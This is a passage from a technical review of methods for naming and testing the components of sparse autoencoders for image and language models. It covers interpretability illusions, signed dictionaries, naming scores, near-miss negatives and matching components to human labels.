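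The images with the most negative codes can show that a name describes only half of a component. Suppose the images with the highest codes show faces turned to the left, and the inactive ones show faces looking straight ahead. The name "turned left" is consistent with both groups. But if the images with the most negative codes show faces turned to the right, "horizontal head angle" is a better name. Most SAEs don't allow this check because their codes cannot be negative.

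### Misleading top examples in language models

A component's top examples can suggest different concepts in different datasets. The best-known warning about this is *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, in which Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied the sentence embeddings of BERT, an early Google language model. They read the ten sentences with the highest values for individual neurons, which are single numbers in the embedding. For neuron 221, the top questions from the website Quora were about the meaning of songs, the top Wikipedia sentences described events and began with a date, and the top sentences from novels had characters pulling objects out of coats, pockets and briefcases.

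To see how common this was, the researchers mixed the top sentences for 25 neurons and 33 random directions with 29 sets of randomly chosen sentences. The two annotators did not know which sets were random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons, 82% of those from random directions, and 14% of the random sets. Neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns across the four text collections.

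A clear theme in the top ten is therefore weak evidence that a direction is special. Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three explanations:

- BERT's embeddings place similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours and have something in common.
- Each text collection occupies its own region of the embedding space, so the neighbours differ from one collection to the next.
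- People see patterns that may not be there. One annotator reported 0.56 patterns per direction and another 1.6.

Some directions kept a meaning across collections. Within one collection, the frequency of a common word rose or fell steadily as a neuron's activation increased for about a quarter of all neuron-word pairs, against 1.7% expected by chance. The pattern held in all four collections for 1.9% of pairs, still far more than expected by chance.

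Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend checking an interpretation on several datasets. For example, the top examples for a direction might show sunglasses in a set of portraits but car windscreens in a set of street scenes. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) partly follows this advice by drawing top examples from a corpus with many sources, but leaves weaker activations to future work.

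Names for the components of learned dictionaries, which the BERT study did not test, can fail in a similar way. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, examined public SAEs for the language model Llama 3.1. Another language model had named the SAEs' components. One component, named "references to coffee", was active on the letters "coff", which Llama processes as one unit, and therefore on "coffin" as well as "coffee". When the researchers suppressed it, a sentence about a funeral used words like "casket" instead of "coffin". A component named after Morocco was likewise active on "mor" in "morsel" and "morals".

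These components are quite consistent, but their names are wrong. Coffee is presumably a much more common topic than coffins, so a namer who sees only typical examples has little reason to consider the spelling. "Coffin" is a good near miss because it starts with the same letters as "coffee" but has an unrelated meaning.

Another component was named for drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", but near misses showed that this name was inaccurate. The component was active after "cup of" and "drank", even when the next word was "poison", but not on the word "coffee" by itself.

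Ronge and colleagues also compared five coffee components from a single layer. For each, they chose ten terms that fitted its name especially well. Only two of the five were more active on their own terms than the other four components were, so the names were a poor guide to how the components differed. They also found problems when they checked how often components were active. For example, one component with a name about climate change was active on 97% of all text units.

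Other components passed the tests. For one named "mentions of coffee and related terms", the researchers wrote sentences at four levels of relevance, from quantum physics to a cappuccino in a coffeehouse, and the component's activation rose at each level. They looked for instructive cases rather than drawing a random sample, so we can't estimate from their study what share of names is wrong.

### Why most SAEs have no negative end

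k-SVD allows negative codes, but most SAEs do not. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, trace this to the functions that set most codes to zero.

They start from a standard method for finding sparse codes. Its first step gives each component a candidate code u. It then replaces u with the code z that minimises

½(z − u)² + the penalty for z.

Suppose the loss includes a fixed penalty λ for each nonzero code, and negative codes are forbidden. Setting the code to zero then gives a loss of ½u², and keeping a positive u gives a loss of λ, so keeping it gives a lower loss only if u is above √(2λ), which is the JumpReLU rule. An L1 penalty leads to a ReLU with an offset, and a limit of k active codes leads to TopK. All three derivations forbid negative codes as a separate condition, which sparsity does not require.

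Banning negative codes makes sense for properties without an opposite, such as sunglasses, which are either present in a photograph or absent. But the ban splits a property such as head angle between two components. If d is the direction for turning left, a signed dictionary can represent a left turn as 2·d and a right turn as −2·d. A dictionary without negative codes needs a second atom, −d, for right turns. Each component then has an ordinary set of top images that gives no sign of the other component, so to find it one has to search the dictionary for an atom that points in nearly the opposite direction.

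Zhu and colleagues propose an alternative, AbsTopK, which keeps the k codes with the largest absolute values, along with their signs. If the candidate codes are 3, −4, 1 and 0.5 and k = 2, TopK keeps 3 and 1, whereas AbsTopK keeps 3 and −4.

Zhu and colleagues compared AbsTopK with TopK and JumpReLU on four language models. AbsTopK reconstructed the embeddings more accurately at most sparsity levels. They also ran six tests on two layers of each model, covering absorption, how well a few components predict labels, and whether one concept can be removed without damaging others. AbsTopK had the best score in 40 of the 48 comparisons, tied in one and lost seven. It had the best score in all 16 comparisons from the two tests that measure how cleanly a concept can be removed from a classifier.

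None of these tests measures whether people can make sense of the negative ends, but the paper gives an example of a single component that contains a meaningful contrast. In pairs of sentences that differed only in the word "man" or "woman", the component had positive codes for "man" and negative codes for "woman". The example doesn't show how often such contrasts occur.

### When the negative end has a meaning of its own

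*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) builds a different signed SAE and tests its negative ends. It extends the *gated* SAE, which computes separately whether a component is active and how strong its code is, and so avoids the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes. In the extended version, each component has a positive and a negative threshold. With the simplest settings, this works like JumpReLU in both directions, so thresholds of 1 and −1 turn −0.4 into zero and leave −2 unchanged.

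The main motive for signed dictionaries was to save space. If a fraction p of all concepts come in opposite pairs, a signed dictionary needs only 1 − p/2 times as many components as an ordinary one, or half as many if every concept has an opposite. Wieciech and colleagues compared signed SAEs of 16,384 components with ordinary gated SAEs of 32,768, at three places in each of two language models. With about 64 active codes per text unit, explained variance differed by at most 0.022 in either direction. The signed SAEs also had a smaller share of components that were never active, by 35 to 82 percentage points.

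The researchers then sampled 150 components that were active on both sides. Two language models, acting as judges, read twelve passages from each side without being told which method had produced them. They described each side separately and described how the two were related. Of the 135 components on which the judges agreed, only two (1.5%) had sides with opposite meanings. One of these contrasted concrete nouns with abstract ones.

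| Pair of sides | Judged unrelated |
| --- | --- |
| Two sides of a sign-aware component | 64% |
| Two sides of an AbsTopK component | 59% |
| Two gated SAE components with nearly opposite atoms | 63% |
| Sides taken from different components at random | 65% |

By this measure, the two ends of a signed component are no more related than two random ends. The contrast between "man" and "woman" so far looks like an exception, although the audit included only 30 AbsTopK components and used different language models.

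The judges could have missed some real contrasts. They recognised a relation in only 75% of cases when both sets of passages came from the same side of a component, and both judges found both sides at least partly interpretable in only 36% of the sampled components. But they correctly labelled all four clear-cut opposites in the calibration set, and the same weaknesses should also affect the comparison with random pairs.

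The training objective explains why the two ends of a component are rarely opposites. Two concepts can share one direction while adding little to the training loss if they seldom occur together, and most such pairs are not opposites. Photographs rarely show both an aquarium and a ski lift, so a signed dictionary could put aquariums at one end of a component and ski lifts at the other.

An end of a component may affect the model's output even if nobody can name it. Wieciech and colleagues edited embeddings along each component's atom, first towards the positive end and then towards the negative, and recorded how the model's next-word predictions changed. They scored each component by correlating the two sets of changes and reversing the sign, so 1 means exactly opposite effects. Components averaged 0.83. Random directions averaged between −0.35 and −0.49 because edits either way disrupted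 the predictions similarly. A signed component can therefore have opposite effects at its two ends even if no single name describes both.

Before treating a component as an axis, it makes sense to name each end without looking at the other and to compare the pair with ends from different components. Images with codes near zero also help test whether the component is an axis. If it represents head angle, faces near zero should look straight ahead, but if it combines aquariums and ski lifts, images near zero will show neither.

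Nobody seems to have run an equally careful audit on images, where the result might differ. Head angle, lighting and face shape vary continuously and have natural opposites, which may be why Goh found meaningful negative ends in a dictionary for faces but few in one for general photographs.

### Scoring how similar a component's images are

Viewing samples by hand is slow for thousands of components. Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, therefore introduced the *Monosemanticity Score*, which measures whether the images that activate a component resemble one another. It rescales the component's codes to run from 0 to 1, and a second image model supplies an embedding of each image. The score is the average similarity over all pairs of different images, with each pair weighted by the product of its codes:

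MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ

Here aₙ is the rescaled code of image n, and sₙₘ is the cosine between the second model's embeddings of images n and m. Suppose three images have codes of 1, 1 and 0.5. The first two have a similarity of 0.8 to each other, and each has a similarity of 0.2 to the third. The score is (0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5.

This formula follows the paper's text. The printed equation divides by the number of pairs instead of the sum of the weights, which appears to be a mistake because a component active on 1% of images could then score at most about 0.0001, while the reported scores go up to 1.

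To compare the score with human judgment, Pach and colleagues showed people the top 16 images for each of two components or neurons and asked which set looked more similar and focused on one thing. Across 1,000 questions, the majority answer matched the score 79% of the time. When the two scores differed by less than 0.1, agreement was 56%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. It was above 90% for the largest differences. Participants saw only top images, so the study does not test whether the score detects problems among images with weaker codes.

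The scores depend heavily on the second model. For the final layer of a large CLIP model, the average neuron scored 0.01 when DINOv2 supplied the similarities and 0.48 when a smaller CLIP model did. The average component of one SAE scored 0.23 with DINOv2 and 0.62 with the smaller CLIP model. A score of 0.48 would therefore be excellent with DINOv2 but only average for a neuron with the smaller CLIP model. Comparisons are more reliable between scores that use the same second model. The scores from both models agreed with people's choices about equally well.

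The neuron scores also hardly varied, with a standard deviation of 0.0002 under DINOv2. Neurons have non-zero values on almost every image, so rescaling probably gives most pairs of images similar weights, which would make the score close to the average similarity of any two photographs. The score would then be low even for a neuron whose top images all showed the same thing. Some of the gap between neurons and SAE components may therefore reflect only how rarely the components are active.

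High scores can be misleading too, because a component active on just two nearly identical photographs scores close to 1. This may be one reason the widest SAEs had both the highest scores (1.00) and some of the lowest (−0.12).

General concepts tend to score lower. Pach and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE on photographs of plants and animals, and the average score rose from 0.06 in the first block, where general concepts tend to be, to 0.24 in the last. "Wears sunglasses" could also score low, since photographs of people in sunglasses may have little else in common. A low score is therefore a reason to look at more of a component's images, but not enough to reject its name.

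## Naming a component and testing the name on held-out images

People choose a name to fit the images in front of them, so those images can't also show that the name is right. A fair test uses new images and checks whether someone who knows only the name can predict which of them activate the component.

### Three separate sets of images

The test needs one set of images for learning the dictionary, another for proposing names and a third for testing those names. With 100,000 photographs, one might use 80,000 for the dictionary and 10,000 for each of the other two sets.

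Testing a component's name on images that weren't used to choose it guards against coincidences. If four of the component's top nine images come from one beach holiday, "beach" will look like part of the concept, and the same nine images will seem to confirm it. Testing on the images used to learn the dictionary can also mislead, because an SAE fits its atoms to those images. A component may exist mainly because the training set contained thirty near-copies of one photograph, and its name could be accurate for those copies but useless for other images.

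Near-copies can also undermine the split, so two photographs of the same person taken a second apart belong in the same set, as do all the patches of one photograph.

Researchers also need separate data for tuning settings, such as the instructions to the namer, because they keep whichever version scored best. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) worked with language models and developed a training method that makes components respond more consistently to rewordings of a text. It improved consistency by 12.3 percentage points on the texts they had used to choose its settings, but by only 8.8 points on texts they had set aside. Some of this drop may have another cause, since the dictionary trained without the method also did worse on the new texts.

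### Predicting codes from a name

A person or a model receives the name and a set of new images, and predicts which images activate the component. The predictions are then checked against the component's actual codes, so nobody has to decide whether the name sounds plausible.

In *detection*, the judge answers yes or no to whether the name fits each image. A common score is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of active images the judge accepts and the share of inactive images it rejects. Guessing gives 50%. If the score counted only active images, the name "photograph" would get a perfect score. A sound score has to fall both when a name covers too few images and when it covers too many, and *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tests whether scores do so.

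In *simulation*, the judge predicts how large each code is, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual codes. For text, researchers also use *fuzzing*, in which the judge sees a passage with some words marked and decides whether the component is active on those words. An image version could outline patches instead.

Paulo and colleagues found that these scores correlated with human ratings of names for text components at 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Simulation cost at least five times as much as the other two. All three are useful for sorting thousands of names, but none is accurate enough to determine whether a particular name is right.

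*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a careful protocol for text. It names components using one set of articles and tests the names on another, with about 500,000 text units in each. The test for each component uses up to 50 active passages, ranging from the strongest codes to the weakest, and 50 random inactive ones.

### A pipeline for images

Chiaburu and colleagues adapted simulation to images in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. Their pipeline has five steps:

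1. Train an SAE on patch embeddings.
2. Divide each image into a grid of 4 by 4 squares, and have LLaVA 1.5, a model that describes pictures, caption the textures, shapes and colours in each square.
3. Find the ten images with the highest average code for a component. Give a language model the captions and codes for five of them, with the codes rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10, and ask for the visual concept that they share. The answer is the name.
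4. Give a language model this name, along with captions for the other five top images and five random images, and have it predict the code of each square.
5. Calculate the correlation between predicted and actual codes over all 160 squares.

One component in a dictionary for bird photographs had a name that described green vegetation, "specifically focusing on the textures, veins, and shapes of leaves". Its score was 0.76. The judge predicted 9 for several squares with an actual value of 5, and 0 for squares with a value of 1 or 2. These errors lowered the score only a little because correlation ignores the overall scale.

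None of the ten test images was used to choose the name, but the five top images come from the same top ten as the naming images, and the images furthest along any direction tend to resemble one another anyway. The test therefore includes few images with moderate codes, which is where the earlier sunglasses example went wrong. The dictionary may also have been trained on the test images. Chiaburu and colleagues split each dataset into training and validation images but don't state outright which part supplied the ranked images. They do report using 5,794 bird photographs, the size of that collection's standard test set, so the dictionary was probably not trained on those.

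Mixing top and random images makes high scores easier to get. Suppose the squares in top images have an average code of 5 with a standard deviation of 2, and all squares in random images have a code of 0. A judge who recognises the top images but doesn't know which squares matter could predict 5 for every square in them and 0 elsewhere, and still get a correlation of 0.87. Calculating a second correlation within the top images alone would show that the judge can't locate the concept.

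Chiaburu and colleagues applied the pipeline to 27 combinations of three datasets, three image models and three kinds of SAE, and scored up to 200 of the most strongly active components in each. All the dictionaries had an explained variance of at least 0.89, but average naming scores were low:

| Kind of SAE | Share of codes active per patch | Average naming score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L1 penalty | 50% | 0.15 to 0.35 |
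| TopK | 20% | 0.02 to 0.16 |
| MP-SAE | 0.8% | 0.28 to 0.43 |

The scores depend on what the captions contain. Shuffling the captions in one L1 dictionary lowered the average score from 0.35 to −0.01.

The second column of the table affects how to interpret the third. Each dictionary has 12,288 components. To rebuild an embedding of at most 768 numbers, the TopK version uses about 2,450 of them and the L1 version uses about 6,100, so neither is sparse in any useful sense. The low TopK scores are therefore poor evidence about TopK dictionaries with 16 or 32 active components.

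Poor captions can also cause a low score. LLaVA captions each square separately, so it may describe a pair of sunglasses as a smooth black curved surface. The namer and the judge could not then recover the concept, however clearly the component represents it.

### The user study

To check the score against people, Chiaburu and colleagues had participants do both the naming and the predicting for two MP-SAE components from the bird photographs, one for branches and one for water. Each participant looked at five top images with the codes written on the squares, described the concept, and then rated the 16 squares in each of ten new images as low, medium or high. Twenty-one people took part, and the researchers dropped five whose descriptions were missing or too vague.

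Most of the remaining 16 participants recognised branches and water. Their predictions had an average correlation with the actual codes of 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, compared with 0.66 and 0.88 for the language model. Across 14 images, the model's score correlated with the participants' at 0.62. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87, so the agreement could be anywhere from slight to very strong. Another six images had codes of zero everywhere, so no correlation could be calculated for them.

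This result shows that people and the model tended to find the same images easy. But the study covered only two components, both with an obvious meaning, so it can't establish whether people understand higher-scoring components better, which is what someone using the score wants to know.

### Measures that disagree

Chiaburu and colleagues also compared the naming score with six common measures of a dictionary, including explained variance, the share of active codes, coherence and the Monosemanticity Score. Only three pairs of measures had a correlation beyond ±0.6 across the 27 dictionaries, and none of these pairs included the naming score or the Monosemanticity Score. Two of the three correlations had the opposite sign from what theory predicts. For example, sparser dictionaries had more similar atoms, although researchers usually hope for dictionaries that are sparse and have well-separated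 atoms. The dictionary with the highest naming score, 0.43, had the second-lowest Monosemanticity Score, 0.001.

The researchers conclude that no single measure can establish that components are interpretable. This is probably true, but some of the disagreement between the measures comes from how they calculated the Monosemanticity Score. They used the printed formula, which appears to contain a mistake that pushes the scores of rarely active components towards zero, so the sparse MP-SAE dictionaries were bound to score badly.

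Other measures varied too little or depended on too little data. The share of component pairs that are ever active on the same image was 1.0000 for 23 of the 27 dictionaries, so it could hardly correlate with anything. Coherence rises to 1 if just one of the 12,288 atoms has a duplicate. A fairer comparison would use the corrected Monosemanticity Score and compare individual components instead of dictionary averages.

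### Random negatives flatter broad names

The choice of inactive images can determine which name scores highest. Suppose a component is active only on people in sunglasses, and the candidate names are "face", "eyewear" and "sunglasses". The judge sees 100 active images and 100 inactive ones. The inactive images are random photographs in one version of the test and near misses in the other, with 50 faces in ordinary glasses and 50 with no eyewear.

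| Name | Active images accepted | Random negatives accepted | Near misses accepted | Balanced accuracy, random | Balanced accuracy, near misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "face" | 100 | 20 | 100 | 90% | 50% |
| "eyewear" | 100 | 4 | 50 | 98% | 75% |
| "sunglasses" | 95 | 1 | 5 | 97% | 95% |

With random negatives, even "face" looks like a good name, and "eyewear" narrowly beats "sunglasses". If the negatives are near misses instead, "face" does no better than chance and the right name leads by 20 points.

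A balanced test also does not reflect how rare the component is. If the component is active on 500 of 50,000 photographs, "eyewear" would fit those 500 and about 1,980 others. Only about one in five photographs that fit the name would activate the component, despite the balanced accuracy of 98%.

Testing with only a few random negatives makes this worse. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that choices in the pipeline account for most of the variation in naming scores. Its detection test used ten random negatives per component. If 4% of inactive images show eyewear, there is a 66% chance that ten random ones include none. With five random images, as in the pipeline of Chiaburu and colleagues, the chance is 82%.

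Some methods find near misses automatically. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* adds up to 50 passages on which the named component is inactive but one with a similar atom is active. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) addresses the problem that one name often fits many components. Its *discrimination score* measures how often the judge rates a text from the named component above one from a neighbour, meaning one of the components active on the most similar sets of texts. A correction that needs less computation divides the detection score by the number of components that share the name, so 0.9 becomes 0.18 if five components are called "eyewear". This is crude, because five components can share an accurate name when one concept has split.

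A judge can sometimes also identify negatives from their format. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examined fuzzing tests for 500 components of GPT-2 on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing components and their names. The active passages were 17 text units long and centred on the strongest activation, so their middle unit was always marked, while the middle unit of inactive passages almost never was. A rule that checked only whether the middle unit was marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language model judges. The judges' lower score suggests that they mostly didn't use this shortcut, but a future judge might, and its score would then not measure how well the names fit.

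If the active images were crops around the strongest patch and the inactive ones were whole photographs, the judge could tell them apart without using the component's name. A simple control is to repeat the test with each component's name replaced by that of another component chosen at random. If the score stays high, the judge is not relying on the name.

### From the name back to new examples

Another way to test a name is to generate new examples from it and check how many activate the component. For images, a text-to-image model could generate the examples.

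In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran this test on language models. For one layer of Google's Gemma-2-9b, texts written from Neuronpedia's default names activated the right component only 21% of the time. With GPT-5's names, the figure was 39%. They also trained a model to write names, rewarding it when texts based on a name activated the component strongly. With that model's names, the figure was 46%.

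A plausible name can fail. For example, Neuronpedia described one component as "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions", but a text about an HTML template, which fits that description, did not activate the component at all. The trained model's name for the component referred to the programming language Dart and some of its libraries. A text based on that name activated the component more strongly than any text Neuronpedia had on record.

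However, the reverse test favours narrow names. If a component covers all sunglasses, "mirrored aviator sunglasses in bright sun" may produce an image that activates the component every time, even though it describes only a small part of what the component covers. This matters for the 46% figure because He and colleagues trained their model on much the same test they used to evaluate it. A good name should also pass the detection test, in which the judge would reject most active images if given the narrow name.

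A component can fail the reverse test even if its name is right, because it may be inactive on some examples that show its concept. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, separated the two problems by leaving out the name. They showed a language model 15 passages that activate a component and had it write ten similar ones. The component's *sensitivity* is the share of new passages that activate it. In early trials they also gave the model an automatically generated name, but the new passages were then less likely to activate the component, apparently because such names were often too general.

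Tian and colleagues analysed 2,061 components from a dictionary of about a million, and 1,347 of them had an excellent naming score of at least 0.9. Of these 1,347, 82 (about 6%) had large gaps, meaning they were active on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 of those were active on no more than a fifth. The true share with large gaps could be higher, because the researchers had to exclude rare components and those that need a long context.

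People who did not know where each passage came from rated 79% of the new passages that failed to activate the component as indistinguishable from its real examples. For new passages that did activate it, the figure was 83%. The gaps therefore appear to be real rather than the result of bad imitations, and absorption is one likely cause.

Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries with 65,000 components to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. Matryoshka SAEs also became less sensitive as they grew, even though their design discourages absorption.

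### Why TopK components drop out

Huang and colleagues used a stricter version of this test on TopK dictionaries for GPT-2. They reworded texts without changing the meaning and checked whether the components that were active on the original stayed active. Common components nearly always did. For rare ones, which they defined as active on between 0.5% and 5% of examples, the result depended on k, the number of codes that TopK keeps:

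| k | Sensitivity of rare components | Examples with a crowded cut-off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

The last column explains the decline. A cut-off is crowded if the candidate code in place k is less than 0.01 above the next one, so a tiny change can swap them. One component held the last of 128 places by 0.022. After a rewording that kept the content, it fell to place 155 and became inactive. Components closest to the cut-off dropped out 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above it.

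Raising k from 32 to 128 also reduced the reconstruction error, so choosing k by explained variance would have produced the least reliable components.

The consistency method mentioned earlier targets these swaps. During training, it penalises the SAE if a component that is active on the original is weaker on the rewording than the competing components just under the cut-off. It worked well for GPT-2 but added only 1.7 points for the language model Qwen and made no clear difference for Gemma.

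The two studies disagree about what lowers sensitivity. Huang and colleagues found that dictionary size had little effect and that more active codes lowered sensitivity. Tian and colleagues found that larger dictionaries lowered it and that more active codes raised it slightly. Several differences between the studies might explain this. The dictionaries in which Tian and colleagues saw the clearest trends were much larger and used JumpReLU, which doesn't fix the number of active components. Huang and colleagues selected rare components and tested them on the average embedding of a whole text, while the SAE had learned its atoms mainly from the embeddings of single text units. It would be premature to choose k for an image dictionary based on either study.

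For images, the equivalent of rewording a text might be a slightly different crop, or a second photograph of the same person taken a moment later. If the sunglasses component is active on only one of the two images, its name is unlikely to be the cause.

### Models that both name and judge

In the image pipeline, the same language model wrote the names and judged them. This circularity is limited because the judge has to predict codes that come from the SAE, so a wrong name will still lead to wrong predictions. But the namer and the judge can misread a name in the same way. If the namer writes "eyewear" for a sunglasses component and the judge also interprets "eyewear" as sunglasses, the score will be high but the name will mislead a human reader. Both also rely on captions from the same model. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reduces the risk of shared errors by having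 models from two companies test each other's names.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, bring people back into the process. DECODE is a program for reviewing the components of a language model's SAE. It shows names from three different models along with three scores for each name, and the user assigns every component to one of five categories:

| Category | What the reviewer finds | Source of the problem |
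| --- | --- | --- |
| Well-explained | The names describe what the active examples share | None |
| Incoherent splitting | Two components divide one concept without a sensible boundary | Dictionary |
| Noisy activation | The active examples have nothing recognisable in common | Dictionary |
| Missed syntax | The names leave out a surface pattern, such as a shared part of a word | Namer |
| Missed context | The names leave out a shared topic, field or tone | Namer |

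It matters whether a fault lies in the name or the component, because a better namer can't repair a bad component. A score alone isn't enough to locate the fault. One component was active on words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "static", and another only on "state". Each had an accurate name and would pass a naming test by itself. A reviewer had to compare the two to see that the first arbitrarily excluded "state".

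Three experts each spent about two hours reviewing a dictionary of 16,384 components for Gemma-2-9b. They assigned final categories to 85–106 components by hand, and a classifier extended their decisions to the rest. By this estimate, 45–51% of the components were well-explained and 43–46% were noisy. When Kim and colleagues assigned the categories using only the scores, they classed 58% of the noisy components as well-explained.

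The percentages for the whole dictionary are rough. The researchers compared the assignments with reference labels for 233 components, using a 0-to-1 measure that weights each category equally. The experts' decisions scored 0.60 to 0.65, but the classifier's extensions of those decisions scored only 0.23 to 0.29. One of the researchers also consulted a language model's reasoning when settling the reference labels, so the check on automated judgment partly relied on one. The finding that scores alone miss many noisy components is more reliable than the exact figures.

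Reviewers should probably look at the images before they see any suggested name. In the sessions, one expert read the proposed names before the examples, and later reversed three decisions after finding patterns that matched the names. The other two experts formed their own ideas first, and Kim and colleagues saw no such effect with them.

### Fixing the names first

Building the dictionary from a list of words removes the need to name its components afterwards. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, do this for CLIP, which places images and text in the same embedding space. They took the 10,000 most common words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases from a large collection of image captions, after removing near-synonyms and offensive material. Each atom is the CLIP embedding of one of these words or phrases, so it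 has a name before the method is applied to any image.

Picture and text embeddings occupy somewhat different regions of the space, so SpLiCE first subtracts the average of each kind. It then keeps the atoms fixed and finds the codes for an image embedding h by minimising

‖h − Dz‖² + 2λ(z₁ + z₂ + …), with no code below zero.

This is sparse coding with an L1 penalty, except that the atoms are not learned. A typical image has 5 to 20 active codes.

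Embeddings rebuilt from these codes kept much of CLIP's ability to classify images, far more than embeddings rebuilt from 15,000 random directions did. But the embeddings rebuilt from word atoms were often no closer to the originals, measured by cosine similarity, than those rebuilt from random directions. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that SpLiCE captures the meaning and leaves out details such as lighting and camera angle. They may be right, but the same result would occur if CLIP represented visual concepts that have no word on the list. The method can't distinguish these explanations because it can only find concepts on its word list.

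ImageNet shows this limit. Many of its classes are animals with longer names, such as "American Staffordshire terrier", and adding the class names to the list raised accuracy considerably. A learned dictionary could have found a component for such a breed without anyone thinking of it in advance. It would also work for DINOv2, which has no text embeddings to use as atoms.

Fixed names still need testing. SpLiCE describes curly-coated retrievers by combining "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog". This is a sensible summary of a black retriever with curly fur, but there is no poodle in the picture. The atom's name is correct by construction, but a judge who used it to predict which images have a high "poodle" code would miss the retrievers.

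## Testing against independent labels and edited images

Many photograph collections come with labels that people added for other purposes. If annotators have already recorded which photographs show sunglasses, one can count how often a component's activations match their labels, without naming the component or using a judge.

### What makes a label independent

A label is independent if the people who made it neither saw the components nor relied on the embeddings. Labels people gave to photographs years before anyone trained the dictionary meet this condition.

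Labels from the model under study are not an independent test of whether a component represents a concept. For example, CLIP can label photographs by taking the dot product of each image embedding with the embedding of the caption "a person wearing sunglasses" and marking every image above a cut-off. But this score measures the same image embedding along a single direction, so a component with nearly the same direction will agree with the labels whatever that direction responds to. If ski goggles also score above the cut-off, the labels and the component will both count them as sunglasses, and their agreement will wrongly seem to confirm that the component represents sunglasses.

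Labels from a closely related model have a similar problem. LLaVA 1.5, which generated the captions for Chiaburu and colleagues, processes images through a CLIP encoder, so its captions would be weak evidence about a CLIP dictionary. A model with a different design and different training data is a better labeller, although two models trained on photographs from the web may still have learned some of the same shortcuts.

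Independent labels can still be wrong. If the CelebA annotators tended to mark dark photographs as blurry, a component for darkness would match the label "blurry" well.

### Precision, recall and F1

To compare a component with a label, one treats every non-zero code as a prediction that the label applies. *Precision* is the share of active images that have the label. *Recall* is the share of labelled images on which the component is active. The *F1 score* combines them:

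F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. The sunglasses component in the earlier example was active on 1,000 of 50,000 photographs. About 300 of these showed sunglasses, and the component missed another 980 that did. Its precision is 30%, its recall is 300/1,280 = 23%, and its F1 is 0.26. Counting only the 100 highest codes as active would raise precision to 90%, but recall would fall to 7% and F1 to 0.13. Simple accuracy would be useless here, since a component that was never active would be correct for 97% of the photographs.

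F1 depends on how common the label is. A component that is active on every image has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to p, the share of images with the label, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). About 48% of CelebA faces are smiling, so this component would get an F1 of 0.65 for smiling, but only 0.04 for a label that applies to 2% of images. A component that scores 0.65 for smiling is therefore no better than one that is always active, though the same score would be impressive for a rare accessory.

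Single components can match simple labels well. In *Exploratory Causal Inference in SAEnce*, Mencattini, Cadei and Locatello (2025) trained an SAE with 9,216 components on CelebA embeddings from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. The best component for hats had an F1 of 0.841, and the best one for eyeglasses had an F1 of 0.748. Several other components reached a moderate F1 for eyeglasses.

### Matching groups of components to labels

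Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used labels to score whole dictionaries. They used two datasets. CUB contains bird photographs with labels for 312 attributes, such as bill shape and breast pattern, and COCO contains photographs of everyday scenes with labels for 80 kinds of object. They took one embedding per photograph from CLIP and from DINOv2, and trained TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU SAEs with 128 to 4,096 components. All except JumpReLU used 32 active codes, about the average number of attributes per bird.

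The simplest way to match a label is to choose the component with the highest F1, but this underrates a dictionary that splits the concept across several components. Suppose 100 photographs show sunglasses. Component A is active on 50 of them, component B is active on the other 50, and neither is active on any other photograph. Each has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, which gives an F1 of 0.67. Their union covers exactly the 100 labelled photographs, so its F1 is 1.

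Klotz and colleagues search for such groups with a greedy method, which resembles matching pursuit but works on yes-or-no values:

1. Choose the component that agrees best with the labelled images.
2. Remove the images it covers from the target.
3. Choose the component that agrees best with the rest of the target, and add it to the group.
4. Repeat until another component no longer raises the F1 of the union, or until the group has three components.

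"Agrees best" can mean the highest F1, but a variant called F0.5, which gives precision more weight than recall, usually worked better. Later components can cover images that the first one missed, but they can't undo its false alarms. Suppose the dictionary also has a component C, which is active on 90 of the 100 sunglasses photographs and on 60 others:

| Component | Precision | Recall | F1 | F0.5 |
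| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.64 |

Choosing by F1 starts with C. The 60 false alarms then stay in the union, and adding A and B raises its F1 only to 0.77. Choosing by F0.5 starts with A or B, adds the other, and reaches 1. (The paper's formula for the final score joins the components with AND, but its text and algorithm use OR. With AND, A and B together would score 0.)

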